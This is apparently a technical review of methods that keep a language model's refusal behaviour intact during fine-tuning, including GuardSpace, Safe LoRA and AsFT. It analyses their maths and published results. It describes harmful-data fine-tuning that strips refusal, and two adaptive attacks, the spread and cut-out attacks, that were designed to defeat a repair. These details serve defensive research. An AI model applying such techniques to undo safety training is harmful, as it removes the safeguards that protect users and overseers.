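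In the main experiment, Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Each cell below gives the percentage of unsafe answers to new harmful prompts, followed by the task score. AsFT penalises updates along harmful directions. SABT was, on average, the safest of the earlier defences.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths | Dialogue summaries | Average |
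|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 / 26.3 | 4.4 / 66.3 | 4.4 / 13.0 | 4.4 / 32.9 | 4.4 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 48.0 / 94.5 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 50.8 / 48.2 | 43.1 / 62.7 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 9.2 / 93.4 | 16.8 / 84.3 | 17.6 / 19.3 | 44.4 / 47.4 | 22.0 / 61.1 |
| AsFT | 6.0 / 93.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 8.0 / 47.5 | 8.1 / 62.8 |
| SABT | 7.2 / 91.7 | 14.0 / 80.7 | 4.0 / 21.8 | 6.0 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 60.7 |
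| GuardSpace | 1.2 / 95.6 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 3.6 / 48.2 | 2.7 / 64.4 |

GuardSpace was the safest method on every task, and it matched or beat ordinary LoRA in task performance. It also preserved safety well, though not perfectly, on newer models. After maths training with the same share of harmful data, the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 12.0% with GuardSpace and 74.0% with ordinary LoRA, compared with 9.6% before fine-tuning.

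The differences were much smaller on harmless maths data. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama-2's unsafe rate only to 8.8%, while GuardSpace finished at 2.8% and AsFT at 2.4%. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so GuardSpace and AsFT differ by one answer here.

Like SPF, GuardSpace sometimes left the model safer than it started. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the fixed projection limits the adapter's first-order effect on harmful inputs. That would explain why safety didn't fall, but not why it rose, because an adapter with no effect on harmful prompts would leave the unsafe rate at 4.4%. Safety may have risen because training on film-review labels makes the model give short, harmless answers to harmful prompts.

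The team also tested the two parts of the method separately. After maths training on Llama-2, the projection with ordinary starting values gave an unsafe rate of 5.2%. The special starting values without the projection gave 52.0%, close to ordinary LoRA's 56.0%, and on news topics they gave 58.8%, compared with 17.6% for ordinary LoRA. So freezing the parts of each matrix that harmful prompts use most did not protect the model by itself, just as freezing high-scoring weights did little in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

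### Why the guarantee weakens from layer to layer

GuardSpace's guarantee applies to inputs that a layer received on the sampled prompts. Suppose that training changes a layer by $\Delta W$, with $\Delta W x = 0$ for the original input $x$, but that earlier layers now send it $x + e$. The output changes by

$$(W + \Delta W)(x + e) - Wx = We + \Delta W e$$

The first term passes on the disturbance from the earlier layers. The second is a new error, which can be larger because the projection still lets the adapter make big changes outside the protected directions.

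Suppose a layer has one output and weights $(4, 1)$, and we protect the input $(1, 0)$, for which the output is 4. Task training then adds $(0, -6)$ to the weights, which doesn't change the output for the protected input. If the earlier layers shift that input slightly, to $(1, 0.3)$, the original weights would give a harmless change in output, from 4 to 4.3, but the trained weights give a large drop, to $4.3 - 1.8 = 2.5$.

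For the sampled prompts, this can't happen if the projection is exact and covers every trainable layer, because no layer then changes the next one's input. The chain can still break in several ways:

- **New prompts.** A harmful prompt outside the sample may have a component that the protected directions miss. The first adapted layer then produces a slightly different output, and later layers can magnify the difference.
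- **Small eigenvalues.** At eight tokens per prompt, 520 prompts supply 4,160 input vectors, more than the 4,096 dimensions of most layer inputs in Llama-2-7B. Unless those vectors happen to lie in a smaller space, no eigenvalue is exactly zero. The method then has to treat very small ones as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate even for the sampled prompts.
- **The answer itself.** GuardSpace collects its inputs from harmful prompts. That protects the model's choice of the first word of its answer, but each later word also depends on the words the model has already written. This may matter little if the opening words usually settle whether the model refuses.

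In the experiments, protection depended heavily on the coverage of the sample. The unsafe rate after maths training was 24.8% with 120 prompts, 4.4% with 220, and between 3.6% and 5.2% with larger samples. Changing the source of the prompts made only a small difference. The protection therefore extends to new prompts of the kind in the test set, even though the mathematics covers only the sampled ones.

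## Filtering updates by the difference between the aligned and base models

Unlike GuardSpace, which needs hundreds of harmful prompts to identify which inputs to protect, another family of methods needs no harmful prompts. These methods compute their directions from the alignment difference, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. In theory, the weight changes that made a model safe also indicate which later changes are acceptable. A trainer needs both sets of weights, which the developers of Llama and Qwen usually publish.

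### Projecting a finished adapter

The best-known method of this kind comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. The trainer fine-tunes a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way, and the filtering happens afterwards. For each adapted weight matrix, the program computes the alignment difference $V$ and builds a projector from it:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{C} = V\,(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\,V^{\top}$$

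It then compares the adapter's update, $\Delta W = BA$, with the projected version:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat{C}\,\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\ \lVert \hat{C}\,\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results, so $s$ is their cosine similarity. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the program replaces $\Delta W$ with $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$ for that matrix. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues interpret a low similarity as a sign that fine-tuning has departed from the alignment difference, and they hypothesise that this departure reduces safety.

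For a true projection, $s$ equals $\lVert \hat{C}\,\Delta W\rVert_F / \lVert \Delta W\rVert_F$, so $s^2$ is the share of the update's squared size that survives. The threshold of 0.35 used for Llama-2 on one task therefore selects the matrices where projection would discard at least 88% of the update's squared size. The filter changes only a few matrices, but it removes most of the update from each of them.

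The published results use two training sets with harmful examples and two without. Attack success is the share of 330 harmful prompts for which the model's response contains no stock refusal phrase. For the dialogue task, the task score is word overlap with a reference summary. For the others, GPT-4 rates the model's general conversation from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Model | Attack success, ordinary → Safe LoRA | Task score, ordinary → Safe LoRA |
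|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.5 → 6.3 |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 94.9% → 6.4% | 5.9 → 5.1 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.3% → 7.0% | 49.0% → 47.6% |
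| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.1 → 5.6 |

In 2024 these were strong results for a method that needs no data and no extra training. But on the contaminated summaries, adding ten safety examples to the training data did about as well, with attack success of 10.3% on Llama-2 and 8.5% on Llama-3. The same ten examples helped little among the 50,000 in Alpaca, where attack success stayed at 80%. The Alpaca figures also overstate the damage from ordinary training. Average harmfulness afterwards was only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the answers that lacked a refusal phrase can't have been very harmful.

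### What the filter leaves behind

The formula for $\hat{C}$ has a problem when $V$ is square, as it is for every matrix that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B. If $V$ has an inverse, then

$$V\,(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\,V^{\top} = V\,V^{-1}\,(V^{\top})^{-1}\,V^{\top} = I$$

and the projection changes nothing. If $V$ has no inverse, neither does $V^{\top}V$, and the formula is undefined. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that this exact version worked, cutting average harmfulness after purely harmful training to 1.18, compared with 4.66 without a defence. Rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix might explain that result.

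The version behind their main results is a shortcut that avoids the inverse and took about 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2:

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

This is a filter rather than a projection. If $V$ has output directions $u_i$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, then $C$ multiplies the part of the update along each $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$. For an $n$ by $n$ matrix, the average of these multipliers is

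$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert V\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert V\rVert_F}{n}$$

which is the root-mean-square size of an entry of $V$. If alignment training moved a typical weight by 0.001, the filter keeps on average a thousandth of the update along each direction. The strongest directions of $V$ keep more, but in most cases the filter comes close to deleting the adapter from that matrix.

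When the training data was purely harmful, filtering seems to have removed almost everything the model learned, so a provider could have got much the same result by discarding the adapter. Hsu and colleagues filtered every adapted matrix in this test. The filtered Llama-2 model was almost indistinguishable from the original, with attack success of 3.0% for both and conversation scores of 6.34 and 6.31. On Llama-3, ordinary training raised the conversation score from 5.18 to 5.85, and filtering lowered it to 5.05.

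The contaminated summaries are a better test because fine-tuning on them also taught the model a useful skill, summarising. With Llama-2, the threshold selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, and the model kept nearly all of that skill. So the harm depended heavily on a few matrices that the task could do without. But the experiment doesn't show that the alignment difference was needed to repair them, since switching off the adapter in the same seven matrices might have worked as well.

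### Penalising movement during training

Safe LoRA changes the weights when training is over, so the other layers can't adjust to the change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, build the restriction into training instead. They split each update into a part along the alignment difference $d$ and a part at right angles to it, and add the size of the second part to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C_d)\,\Delta W\rVert_2, \qquad C_d = d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}\,d^{\top}$$

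The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still move at right angles to $d$ if the task benefits enough, so the penalty is less strict than a projection. Yang and colleagues found that any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 worked, and that task accuracy fell above that range.

The AsFT team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The share of unsafe answers averaged 35.5% after ordinary LoRA training, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Average task scores were 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively. On news classification with four different models, the unsafe shares averaged 43.1%, 12.2% and 7.6%, in the same order. AsFT's figures for film reviews, news and maths match those in the GuardSpace comparison to the decimal, so the GuardSpace team probably reused them rather than replicating the results.

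Safe LoRA did much worse here on maths (36.0% unsafe) than its own paper suggests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that studies in this area differ in the layers adapted, the training settings, and the harmful questions and judges used. They recommend first choosing the training settings by task performance, so that every method starts from a model somebody would want to use.

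It is also unclear how much AsFT owes to the alignment difference. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between $d$ and the updates produced by harmful training, and it averaged 0.0006. If $d$ is a single direction, the penalised part then contains more than 99.9999% of the squared size of such an update, and the penalty is practically the same as

$$\lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2$$

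which simply discourages large changes of any kind. (Reading $d$ as a square matrix with an inverse doesn't help, because $C_d$ is then the identity and the penalty is zero.)

Yang and colleagues ran a comparison that penalised only movement along $d$, and harmfulness stayed high. They take this as evidence that the direction matters. But if harmful updates have almost no component along $d$, penalising that component could have little effect. The missing control is a plain penalty on the size of the update, with $\lambda$ adjusted to allow the same amount of movement.

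A variant of AsFT works for models without a published base version. It trains on harmful data to find a harmful direction, then steers fine-tuning away from it. Across five training-set sizes, an average of 14.8% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0% with the variant and 3.2% with standard AsFT. Restricting one known harmful direction was therefore less effective than restricting nearly every direction.

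### The perturbation experiment

The case for AsFT rests on an experiment that needs no fine-tuning task. Yang and colleagues shifted the weights of an aligned model along a chosen direction and measured the relative distance the weights could move before safety broke down.

| Model | Along the alignment difference | Along a harmful update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
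| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the result a "narrow safety basin", a valley that is long in the direction of the alignment difference and steep across it. They treat every direction at right angles to the difference as potentially harmful, because harmful updates are nearly at right angles to it.

That last step doesn't follow, because even two random directions in a model with 7 billion weights would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.00001. (Yang and colleagues report 0.0085 for their random direction, far more than chance would produce, and don't explain why.) Useful updates are presumably nearly perpendicular too, although their table of similarities doesn't include them.

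The harmful direction is also an extreme choice because it comes from training that removes refusal, so random directions would be a fairer comparison. Peng and colleagues, whose work AsFT builds on, found in 2024 that a model stays safe when its weights move in random directions, up to some distance from their starting point. So the orthogonal space contains some directions that destroy refusal quickly and many others that don't.

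### Two meanings of "safety direction"

AsFT and the gradient projection methods use "safety direction" to mean different things. In AsFT, it is the direction in which alignment training moved the model, and the method penalises movement at right angles to it. In SPF and SafeGrad, it is a direction in which a small movement would change the current model's safety, and both methods keep updates at right angles to it. This is why both approaches can work even though they appear to contradict each other.

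Take a model with two weights. The base model is at $(0, 0)$ and the aligned model at $(3, 0)$, so the alignment difference points along the first weight. A new task calls for the change $(-1, 0.3)$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the movements away from the aligned model, and suppose refusal fails once the safety loss exceeds 0.5. The loss could have either of two shapes:

$$L_{\text{flat}} = 0.1x^2 + 10y^2, \qquad L_{\text{steep}} = 10x^2 + 0.1y^2$$

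The first is flat along the alignment difference and the second is steep along it. The base model, at $x = -3$, is unsafe under both, with losses of 0.9 and 90.

| Change applied | Safety loss, flat along the difference | Safety loss, steep along the difference |
|---|---|---|
| All of it: $(-1, 0.3)$ | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Only the part along the difference: $(-1, 0)$ | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| Only the part at right angles: $(0, 0.3)$ | 0.9 | 0.009 |

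With the flat shape, the sensitive direction is the second weight. AsFT suppresses movement there because that direction is perpendicular to the alignment difference. A method that protects the most sensitive direction also suppresses this movement. With the steep shape, the two methods do opposite things, and AsFT keeps the harmful part of the update.

The perturbation experiment supports the flat shape, at least when the second axis is a harmful update. Even then, movement along the alignment difference is safe only for a limited distance, because the base model lies on the same line and a long enough step towards it undoes the alignment training. Neither Safe LoRA's filter nor AsFT's penalty distinguishes steps towards the base model from steps away from it.

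In a model with billions of weights, a few directions across the valley may be steep while the rest are flat, and a task could use the flat ones without harming refusal. Protecting only the steep directions would allow this, whereas AsFT penalises movement in every direction across the valley.

### Whether the alignment difference is specific to safety

Alignment training teaches a model to refuse, but also to follow instructions, hold a conversation and format its answers. The difference between the aligned and base models contains all of this. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tests whether any part of that difference is specific to safety, using four experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models.

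The first experiment fine-tunes each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 maths problems from the MetaMathQA collection and once on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. The team takes the $k$ strongest output directions $U_k$ of the alignment difference in each matrix, and keeps only the part of the finished update that lies inside their span:

$$W = W_{\text{aligned}} + U_k U_k^{\top}\,\Delta W$$

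One control replaces $U_k$ with $k$ directions drawn at random from the singular vectors of the alignment difference. Another uses $k$ directions from a random matrix.

The share of the update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to $k$, and was about the same for harmful updates, maths updates and the random controls. If the strongest directions belonged to safety, harmful updates would have been concentrated there and maths updates would not.

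Behaviour did differ, as the table shows for runs that kept half the directions, with the random matrix as the control. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to AdvBench prompts.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after full update | Strongest half / random half | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Strongest half / random half |
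|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% / 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% / 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% / 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% / 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% / 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |

Maths training improved maths more when it acted through the strongest half of the directions in the alignment difference, and harmful training also did more harm. The paper concludes that the model's behaviour changes easily along these directions, whatever the change is for.

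This counts against the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, which treats the same directions as the safe ones. It doesn't contradict AsFT's perturbation experiment, because the alignment difference is only one combination of these directions. The team's subspace also includes every other change to the same outputs, and many of those could be harmful.

The claim that both kinds of learning gained equally is harder to support. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half raised harmfulness about twice as much as the random half (0.87 against 0.41), but improved maths accuracy only slightly more (6 points against 5). The two smaller Qwen models showed a similar imbalance, while in Llama-3.2-1B the effects were about equal. The accuracies are rounded to whole percentages and the tables give no error bars, so these results leave open the possibility of a safety-specific component but aren't strong evidence for one.

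### Removing the strongest directions

The second experiment is closer to a practical defence. The team fine-tuned a model on 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the finished update. If the harmful learning had been in these directions, harmfulness should have fallen faster than maths accuracy.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the strongest directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases. A defender would therefore have done better to choose directions at random.

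The numbers behind this result are hard to check. The captions of the published tables describe keeping the part of the update inside the subspace, and the values rise as the subspace grows, which doesn't fit an experiment about removal. On Llama-2-7B, with half the directions, the alignment subspace and the random one both gave 25% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 2.15, compared with 30% and 3.08 for the full update. So whichever operation was used, the alignment subspace was no better than the random one at picking out harm in this test.

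The team also checked whether a hidden loss of ability or a tendency to refuse everything could explain the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point across all settings, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Filtering ten different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, also failed to separate safety from maths.

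### Comparing updates and activations directly

Safety might still have its own subspace outside the strongest alignment directions. The third experiment tests for this by comparing whole updates, using the same kind of overlap measure that Zhang and colleagues applied to safety gradients.

Alignment training and harmful training change refusal in opposite ways, so if there were a dedicated safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the strongest overlap was between maths and harmful training. The overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the strongest in any layer of any of the five models.

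The comparison is slightly uneven because the maths and harmful runs started from the same aligned model and used the same optimiser settings, whereas alignment training started from the base model and used far more data. Some of the similarity between the maths and harmful runs could come from their shared starting point. Comparing two unrelated harmless tasks trained from the same aligned model would show how much overlap to expect from the starting point alone.

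The fourth experiment examined activations instead of weights. The team passed 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths.

This is the weakest of the four results as evidence against a safety direction. The main directions of a set of activations are those along which they vary most, and two groups can share these directions while differing in their average position along one of them. Wei and colleagues' classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt in many of Llama-2's attention heads, so a linear difference does exist. The paper accepts that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a given model, but disputes the stronger claim that these form a stable, safety-specific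 subspace that a trainer can edit without affecting anything else.

The team repeated the weight experiments with a narrower target than general alignment training. They trained base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, then used the resulting weight difference in place of the alignment difference. The outcome was similar, but these models were not very safe to begin with, so there was little safety behaviour for a subspace to capture. Their harmfulness scores were 3.41 for Llama 1B and 3.54 for Llama 7B, compared with 2.80 and 1.74 for Meta's aligned versions. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained by direct preference optimisation gave the same pattern.

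### Shrinking as a control

If the alignment difference doesn't single out safety, Safe LoRA's results need another explanation. The arithmetic of its filter suggests that size is part of it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests this by comparing a projected update with an update that has only been made smaller:

$$\Delta W_{\text{filtered}} = C\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{shrunk}} = \frac{\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}\,\Delta W$$

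The shrunk update and the filtered update have the same size in every matrix. The shrunk update keeps the direction that harmful training gave it, so any advantage of the filtered update must come from its direction. The team used $C = VV^{\top}/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $V$. This version keeps the strongest alignment direction in full and reduces all the others.

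They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples in four ways. Two were ordinary LoRA runs. The other two tried to defeat a different repair, which removes the two strongest singular directions of the update. One spread the update evenly over many directions, and the other removed its own two strongest directions every 25 steps. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts refused after each repair, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the original model. The percentages in the headings show how much of the update's size remained after each repair.

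| Training run | No repair | Alignment filter on every matrix (8–17% left) | Shrinking to the same size (8–17% left) | Random subspace (42–46% left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all matrices, 5 passes | 0.00 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Ordinary, attention only, 3 passes | 0.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.02–0.22 |
| Spread attack | 0.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.44–0.78 |
| Cut-out attack | 0.02–0.06 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |

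Against the spread attack, both repairs left 8% of the update's size and restored refusal completely, so the alignment difference added nothing beyond what shrinking could provide. The curvature formula may help explain why shrinking is so effective. If the loss of safety grows with the square of the movement, cutting the movement to 8% of its original size cuts the loss to 0.64%. The two adaptive attacks also made smaller changes to begin with, with an average update size per matrix of about 0.23, compared with 0.61 for the five-pass ordinary run.

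Against the ordinary runs, the alignment filter was clearly better than shrinking, so the direction of what remained mattered. This doesn't prove that the alignment difference works better than other filters would. A filter changes the update's direction as well as its size, so the filtered update moves less far along the original harmful direction than the shrunk one does, and other filters might share that advantage. The random subspace doesn't settle the question because it left 42% to 46% of the update, several times as much as the alignment filter did. A random filter reduced to the same size would be a better control.

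The filter also had to act on every matrix to work this well. Safe LoRA normally changes only the matrices that fall below a similarity threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, which is stricter than Hsu and colleagues' 0.35, refusal after the ordinary runs stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.7, refusal reached 0.52 to 0.80 for one run and 0.06 to 0.12 for the other.

The training data contained nothing useful, so the experiment could not measure how much useful learning a customer would lose to such strong filtering. An adapter reduced to a tenth of its size would probably also lose much of what it had learned about its task.

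### How far the negative results reach

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* concludes from its experiments that defences based on projection or filtering are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. The weight experiments support this only for subspaces computed from a finished alignment or safety update and then applied to a finished fine-tuning update. In that setting, the strongest alignment directions may not be specific to safety.

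The conclusion is less secure for methods that choose their directions differently, such as SPF and WSR-Tune, because none of the four experiments used their kinds of direction. SPF computes its directions from the current safety gradient at each step and removes them only when the task conflicts with safety. It only needs to detect that a direction carries a harmful change at that moment in training, even if the direction is useful for maths in general. WSR-Tune rotates each matrix to fit the inputs from harmful prompts, whereas the experiments filtered the outputs.

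Filtering during training also lets the model adapt. Removing half of a finished update leaves a half that was not trained to work alone, so some loss of maths accuracy is unavoidable. If the restriction applies from the first step, training may find another solution. SPF barely reduced maths accuracy, which would be surprising if every projection reduced accuracy in proportion to how much of the update it removed.

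The experiments also used the strongest directions without first removing those shared with ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues separated refusal from general ability most clearly when they removed that overlap, although they were trying to break refusal rather than preserve it.

These replies support projection in general more than they support using the alignment difference. The reductions in harmful answers that Hsu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report may well be real, but neither team showed that they depend on the difference between the aligned and base models. Someone who has both sets of weights can check this with little compute. Multiplying the whole adapter by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and so on gives a series of models with different balances of refusal and task accuracy, without using the base model. A filter built from the alignment difference is worth using only if it produces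 a better model than any in that series.

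## Why protection can weaken as harmless training continues

Safe LoRA acts once, on a finished adapter, but a mask or projection chosen on the aligned model has to keep working for thousands of steps while the rest of the model changes. Springer and colleagues argue that it can't do this, because the curvature of the task's loss turns the gradient towards the directions that refusal depends on, even if the gradient starts at right angles to them.

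### The theory

Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path instead of a series of steps. The weights start at the aligned model $\theta^*$ and follow $d\theta/dt = -g(\theta)$, where $g$ is the task gradient. For plain gradient descent, the time $t$ is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Near the start, the path is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

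with $g$ and its matrix of derivatives $\nabla g$ both taken at $\theta^*$. The first term is the path's velocity and the second its acceleration. Even if the velocity avoids the sensitive directions, the acceleration may point into them.

Let $F$ be the Fisher information on safety prompts and $P$ the projection onto its $d$ leading eigenvectors, which span the sensitive subspace. The theory, which they call the *alignment instability condition*, requires three things of the aligned model:

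- Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ leading eigenvalues are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
- Initial orthogonality: the task gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so $\lVert P g\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
- Curvature coupling: the acceleration does have such a component, so $\lVert F^{1/2} P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$.

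The factor $F^{1/2}$ gives more weight to directions with higher curvature. Under these conditions, Springer and colleagues prove that movement into the sensitive subspace grows with the square of time:

$$\lVert F^{1/2} P\,(\theta(t) - \theta^*)\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,t^2 - c\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The safety loss is roughly half the square of the left-hand side, so they conclude that it grows at least with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the length of training would multiply the damage by 16. They offer this as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden. If the task gradient already has a sizeable component in the sensitive subspace at the start, the damage begins with the first step and grows with $t^2$ instead.

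### The drift in two weights

Take a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero. The task loss is $-x - 0.5xy$ and the safety loss is $50y^2$, so refusal depends only on $y$. The task gradient is

$$g = (-1 - 0.5y,\; -0.5x)$$

At the origin this is $(-1, 0)$, and the first step changes only $x$. But once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also lowers the task loss, so training starts to raise it. At first $x$ is about $t$, which makes $y$ grow at a rate of $0.5t$ and gives

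$$y \approx 0.25t^2, \qquad 50y^2 \approx 3.125\,t^4$$

The safety loss is about 0.0003 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.005 at $t = 0.2$. The theorem's formula gives the same result, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 5$.

### What happens when the trainer projects every step

If the trainer freezes $y$ at every step, $y$ and the safety loss both stay at zero, however long training lasts. The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $Q = I - P$ be the projection that removes the sensitive part of each step. The path follows $d\theta/dt = -Qg$, and its acceleration is $Q(\nabla g)Qg$. The part of the acceleration inside the sensitive subspace is $PQ(\nabla g)Qg$, which is zero because $PQ = 0$.

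The theorem therefore covers training whose gradient starts at right angles to the sensitive subspace but can turn later, and it doesn't apply to training that projects the gradient at every step. Springer and colleagues nevertheless present it as a reason why projection gives only temporary protection, and they add that the projection would need continual updating to follow the subspace as it changes.

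That qualification points to the real danger for a fixed projection, which is that the sensitive direction itself can turn. Change the safety loss to $50(y + 0.25x^2)^2$. At the origin nothing is different, since $y$ is still the only sensitive direction and has the same curvature. But the safe settings now lie along the curve $y = -0.25x^2$, so $y$ has to fall as $x$ grows. If the trainer freezes $y$ at zero, $x$ equals $t$ and the safety loss is

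$$50\,(0.25t^2)^2 = 3.125\,t^4$$

which is the same fourth-power growth as before. The mask has held $y$ exactly where it was, but refusal now depends on a combination of $y$ and $x$.

The table also includes a safety loss that curves the other way.

| Safety loss | Training | Loss at $t = 0.1$ | Loss at $t = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50y^2$ | No protection | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |
| | $y$ frozen | 0 | 0 |
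| $50(y + 0.25x^2)^2$ | No protection | 0.0013 | 0.0201 |
| | $y$ frozen | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |
| | Direction recomputed at every step of 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.00001 |
| $50(y - 0.25x^2)^2$ | No protection | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 |
| | $y$ frozen | 0.0003 | 0.0050 |

Recomputing the direction at every step nearly eliminates the damage, because the direction turns only slightly within a single step. An outdated mask can do more harm than no mask. In the last pair of rows, unprotected training happens to drift along the curve of safe settings, and freezing $y$ forces the model off that curve.

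### How much the proof establishes

The last safety loss in the table is also a problem for the theorem. It meets all three conditions at the origin, with the same values as before, but grows as about $0.012\,t^8$. The three conditions therefore do not guarantee fourth-power growth.

The gap in the proof comes from the error in its quadratic estimate of the safety loss. This error is proportional to the cube of the distance travelled, which is itself proportional to $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$. Springer and colleagues subtract this error from a term of order $t^4$, then keep only the $t^4$ term. For small $t$ the cubic term is larger (at $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001), so the bound may be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing.

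An appendix deals with turning. It assumes that the Fisher matrix changes smoothly, and it reduces the guaranteed drift to

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \rho\right)t^2$$

minus the same smaller terms, where $\rho$ grows with the speed at which the sensitive subspace turns. Springer and colleagues describe turning as adding only constant-factor and lower-order corrections. But $\rho t^2$ is of the same order as the drift and can cancel it. They require $\gamma > \rho$, although the expression is positive only when $\gamma > 2\rho$. The cubic remainder also reappears.

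The appendix treats turning only as something that might weaken the drift of unprotected training. The paper has no theorem about whether turning defeats a fixed projection. It also calls safety loss "structurally inevitable", which is a stronger claim than its proofs support. The theory does show how a task can damage refusal even though its first gradient looks harmless, which is a good reason not to judge a dataset by one measurement at the start of training.

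### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues found that the Fisher eigenvalues fall steeply, which supports the low-rank condition. Their overlap score, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, tracked harmfulness fairly well in full fine-tuning but not with LoRA.

None of the experiments measures how the safety loss grows over time, and none trains with a projection. They score each model's harmfulness once before fine-tuning and once after, which isn't enough to distinguish fourth-power growth from any other kind. The overlap score also isn't adjusted for the size of the update, so a high score may only mean that the weights moved a long way. Dividing the score by $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ would correct for this.

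The harmfulness scores also suggest that this weakening isn't inevitable. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the harmfulness of answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised the average from 1.24 to 3.42 on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 on Llama-3.2-3B. When the Llama model was trained with LoRA, its average was 1.10 after either the same problems or a set of dialogue summaries. Under the theory, different amounts of coupling could explain such differences, but nobody has measured $\gamma$ in these models.

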